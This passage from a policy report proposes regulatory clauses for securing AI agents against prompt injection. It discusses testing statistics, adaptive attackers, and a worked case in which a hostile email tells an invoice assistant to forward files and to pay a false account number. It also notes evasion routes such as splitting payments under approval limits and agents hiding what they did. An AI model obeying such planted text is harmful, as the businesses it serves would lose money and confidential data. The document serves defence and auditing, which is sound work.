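| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | 1 |

A product could pass a test of 3,000 attempts without a single failure and still hand over money or files ten times in 10,000 hostile messages. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that summarises news, but it probably isn't for one that can empty a bank account, unless something else limits each loss.

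A small test also fails many good products. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would get through 300 attempts without a failure only about 22% of the time, and its vendor would be tempted to run the test again. But an agent exactly at the 1% limit passes about one test in twenty, so if its vendor can run the test 20 times and report only the best result, the chance of a pass is nearly two in three. A result rule must therefore require a record of every run.

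*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked. An auditor who counts an attack as successful only when the agent forwards files will miss a payment to the wrong account. A low number of customer complaints is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Victims of a hijacked agent may be even less likely than patients to report harm, because an attacker can make the agent hide what it did.

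### Why adaptive attackers break the arithmetic

The formula treats the attempts as independent, like separate patients in a trial. When an attacker adapts, the attempts depend on one another, which affects the calculation.

Attempts that reword the same attack may not be independent. Suppose an auditor takes ten attack ideas and words each one 30 ways. If all the versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts provide little more evidence than ten independent ones. With n = 10, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%, compared with 1% for n = 300.

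An attacker also doesn't choose attacks at random. If one wording in 10,000 always works on a certain agent and the others never do, the average success rate is 0.01%, and a random test of 3,000 wordings would miss the dangerous one about 74% of the time. An attacker who finds it can send it to 10,000 companies that use the same agent and succeed 10,000 times, when one would expect a single success based on the average rate.

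Finally, an attacker learns from each attempt. If the agent ignores an order but repeats a false claim, the attacker's next email will contain a better false claim. The probability of success changes between attempts, so no single value of p describes the test.

An auditor can roughly restore independence by counting each attacking team as one attempt, provided the teams don't share what they find. If 20 teams each spend a week on a product and all fail, the formula gives an upper limit of about 14% for the chance that another team of similar skill and budget would succeed. Bringing the limit below 1% would take about 300 teams, which few vendors could afford.

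Adaptive testing is therefore good at exposing a weak product but can't certify a very low attack success rate at a reasonable cost. It would be better to require vendors to publish how many people attacked the product, for how long, what they knew and what they achieved. For actions that could do serious harm, it makes more sense to require a check that an auditor can inspect directly.

### Seven candidate clauses

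The clauses below combine design rules and process rules, with testing as evidence of compliance. A "consequential action" is one that moves money, sends information to an outsider, deletes or alters important records, or changes what the agent is allowed to do.

1. The runtime must record where each piece of data came from, keep that record when the agent copies, summarises or saves the data, and treat data without a record as untrusted.
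2. Before each consequential action, software outside the model must check the action and its arguments against rules that untrusted content cannot change.
3. The software must decide each time from current permissions and must not rely on an earlier approval.
4. The more harm an action could do, the stronger the approval it must need. The person approving must see the values that matter and where they came from.
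5. The system must log every consequential action, the origin of its arguments and the result of the check, in a place where the agent cannot alter the log.
6. Before release and after every significant change, people who know the defences must attack the complete product and adapt their attacks to it.
7. The company must be able to stop the agent at once and revoke all its access without locking out the user.

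The wording is a synthesis, and no existing framework contains all seven. Most of the ideas behind them do have a source.

| Clause | Failure it addresses | Source of the idea | What the synthesis adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Origin | A stranger's claim passes for the company's own record | Research designs such as CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE | Making it a duty, and extending it to saved notes |
| 2. Outside check | The model obeys planted text | Li and colleagues; OWASP's list for agentic applications | The requirement that untrusted content cannot change the rules |
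| 3. Each action | An old approval outlives the reason for it | The joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate | Nothing of substance |
| 4. Approval | People approve too much, or can't see what is wrong | The joint guidance; Singapore's framework; Li and colleagues | What the person approving must see |
| 5. Logs | Nobody can establish what happened | The joint guidance | The origin of each argument |
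| 6. Adaptive tests | A good score on old attacks hides a weakness | Li and colleagues; Narisetty and colleagues | A duty to test the complete product at set times |
| 7. Stop and revoke | A hijacked agent keeps working | The US agencies' October practices; a NIST workshop | Keeping the user's own access intact |

The timing in clause 6 has a precedent. Coglianese and Crum describe a US government memorandum that told federal agencies to test the AI they use at least once a year and after significant changes. The memorandum followed an executive order that President Trump has since rescinded. For an agent, a significant change should include a new model, a new tool or a new source of outside text, because each can open a route for attack that the last test didn't cover.

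Clause 4 needs a limit on totals as well as on single actions. If the assistant can pay up to £500 without approval, an attacker who gets it to make 20 payments of £450 takes £9,000 without anyone's approval. Li and colleagues suggest combining permissions based on an agent's role with a limit on the total risk it may accumulate. They also suggest sending people regular summaries of what the agent did, which would help a manager notice the 20 payments without having to approve each one.

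### The clauses applied to the invoice assistant

The hostile email in the office manager's inbox contains an order to forward confidential files and a false account number for a known supplier.

| Clause | Effect on (a) | Effect on (b) | Evidence an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Origin | Identifies the order as a stranger's | Identifies the number as a stranger's claim | The record for one account number, followed from email to saved note to payment |
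| 2. Outside check | Blocks it if the rules limit who may receive files | Blocks it if the rules compare the number with the company's record | The results of forbidden calls sent straight to the check, and a list of every tool that can pay or send |
| 3. Each action | Blocks it only if the company has withdrawn access to the files | None, because the assistant may still make payments | A test in which the company removes a permission halfway through a task |
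| 4. Approval | Stops it if the manager refuses | Stops it if the manager sees both numbers and refuses | The approval screen, and how often staff refuse planted requests |
| 5. Logs | Shows afterwards which files left | Shows afterwards where the number came from | A failed attempt to alter the log with the assistant's own credentials |
| 6. Adaptive tests | May reveal the weakness before release | The same, if the testers also try false values | The record of every run, with the testers' time and knowledge |
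| 7. Stop and revoke | Prevents further leaks | Prevents a second payment | A timed drill |

Clause 2 provides most of the protection in the case of the forwarded files. In the case of the false account number, it works only if the company also has a register of accounts or the origin record from clause 1. The clause mentions arguments because a company that read it narrowly could check only that the assistant may make payments, and would then send the money to the thief.

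An auditor could test this in an afternoon. The auditor adds a dummy supplier to the accounts system, emails a notice of new bank details from an outside address, and asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. The payment should stop, the manager should see the old and new account numbers together, and the log should record the outside sender. The auditor then bypasses the model and submits the same payment directly to the check. If the assistant passes the first test but the check lets the second payment through, the company was relying on the model's judgement without knowing it.

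Next, the auditor asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, lets it save its notes and requests the payment a few days later. This catches software that stops tracking a number's source once the assistant has written the number down. To test clause 7, the auditor starts a task that includes a scheduled payment, then asks the company to shut the assistant down. Closing the chat window may leave the payment in the bank's queue and the assistant's access token still working.

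These clauses wouldn't prevent all harm. A false amount below the spending limit would go through unless the company compared it with a purchase order. If the email made the assistant leave an urgent deadline out of a summary, clauses 2, 3 and 4 wouldn't help because there would be no action to block, though testers working under clause 6 could measure how often this happens. A company that met every clause could therefore say how much money an attacker could take through the assistant, but it couldn't promise that the assistant's answers were true.

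### Should a law prescribe a design?

The main worry about design rules such as clauses 1 and 2 is that they can lock in a method before it is ready. Version 3.2.1 of the card standard stayed in force for more than five years. If lawmakers had chosen an agent design in 2025, they might well have picked CaMeL, which was then among the most rigorous. CaMeL later completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, though nobody had adapted it to them. Li and colleagues want a deterministic layer in every agent, but they admit that nobody yet knows how to specify all the legitimate sequences of actions for an open-ended agent, and that very detailed permissions are hard to write, verify and maintain.

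Supporters can reply that a law needn't name a design. Clause 2 describes a property that very different systems could have, including ROPE, a fixed list of payees at the company's bank, and an assistant that prepares payments for a person to release. The card standard now lets a company either follow the stated control or use the "customized approach", in which it meets the control's objective in its own way (PCI Security Standards Council, *PCI DSS v4.0 Is the Customized Approach Right for Your Organization*). A company that uses this approach must document its control, show by a risk analysis that it protects at least as well as the standard one, test it and monitor it over time (PCI Security Standards Council, *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach*).

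The same arrangement would suit AI agents. The law could state the objective, and a standards body could publish a default design and revise it as research improves. A developer with a better design could use it without waiting for a new law, after proving that it is better.

Small companies are harder to accommodate. The Council recommends the customized approach only for organisations with mature risk management, and warns that a company may not be a good candidate if it needs its assessor's help to design a control. A ten-person firm would therefore have to use the default, whatever the cost. If every buyer of an assistant had to build an origin-tracking system, only large companies could afford to use agents. Most of this burden disappears if the vendor has to build the check and the buyer only has to keep its supplier list current.

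Regulators can also scale duties to risk. The card standard does this by transaction volume. According to Rahaman and colleagues, every merchant fills in a questionnaire and undergoes remote scans, but only those with more than a million transactions a year face on-site audits, which can be optional below six million. For agents, company size is a poor guide to risk, because a tiny firm can give its assistant access to a client's savings. Duties would be better scaled to what the agent can do. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking what the worst outcome could be, and whether a person doing the same job would need regulating.

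| What the agent can do | Duties that seem proportionate |
|---|---|
| Read public pages and answer questions | Tell users that answers may be wrong; publish test results |
| Read private data or make changes that are easy to undo | Clauses 3, 5 and 7, and a limit on where data can go |
| Move money, send private data to outsiders or make lasting changes | All seven clauses, with an outside audit above a set possible loss |

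These tiers are also a synthesis. They would let a company start with simple uses and take on more duties as it gave the agent more power. That fits the joint guidance, which recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The tier should depend on what the agent's credentials allow, not on how the vendor describes the product, because a vendor might call a payment tool a "draft" tool to stay in a lower tier.

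The objection about paperwork has the most evidence behind it. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Security Insights with EUCM Speaker Chris Novak*, many organisations treat card-security controls as a checklist, and the controls then fail when circumstances change. Agents change faster than shops do, since a vendor can replace the model overnight. But this is a reason to audit by experiment more than to avoid design rules, because process rules produce even more paperwork. Documents alone won't get a company through an audit in which the auditor sends a forbidden payment to the check and watches what happens.

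Flexible wording still leaves one problem. Some agents operate a computer by clicking on the screen, and a check based only on a click's position can't distinguish a payment from a harmless button. Clause 2 would keep such an agent off the bank's website until its vendor could check what each click does, or until the bank itself enforced the list of payees. Critics could fairly call that a ban on a useful product, but it seems justified for payments because the company can still let the agent fill in the form and have a person submit it.
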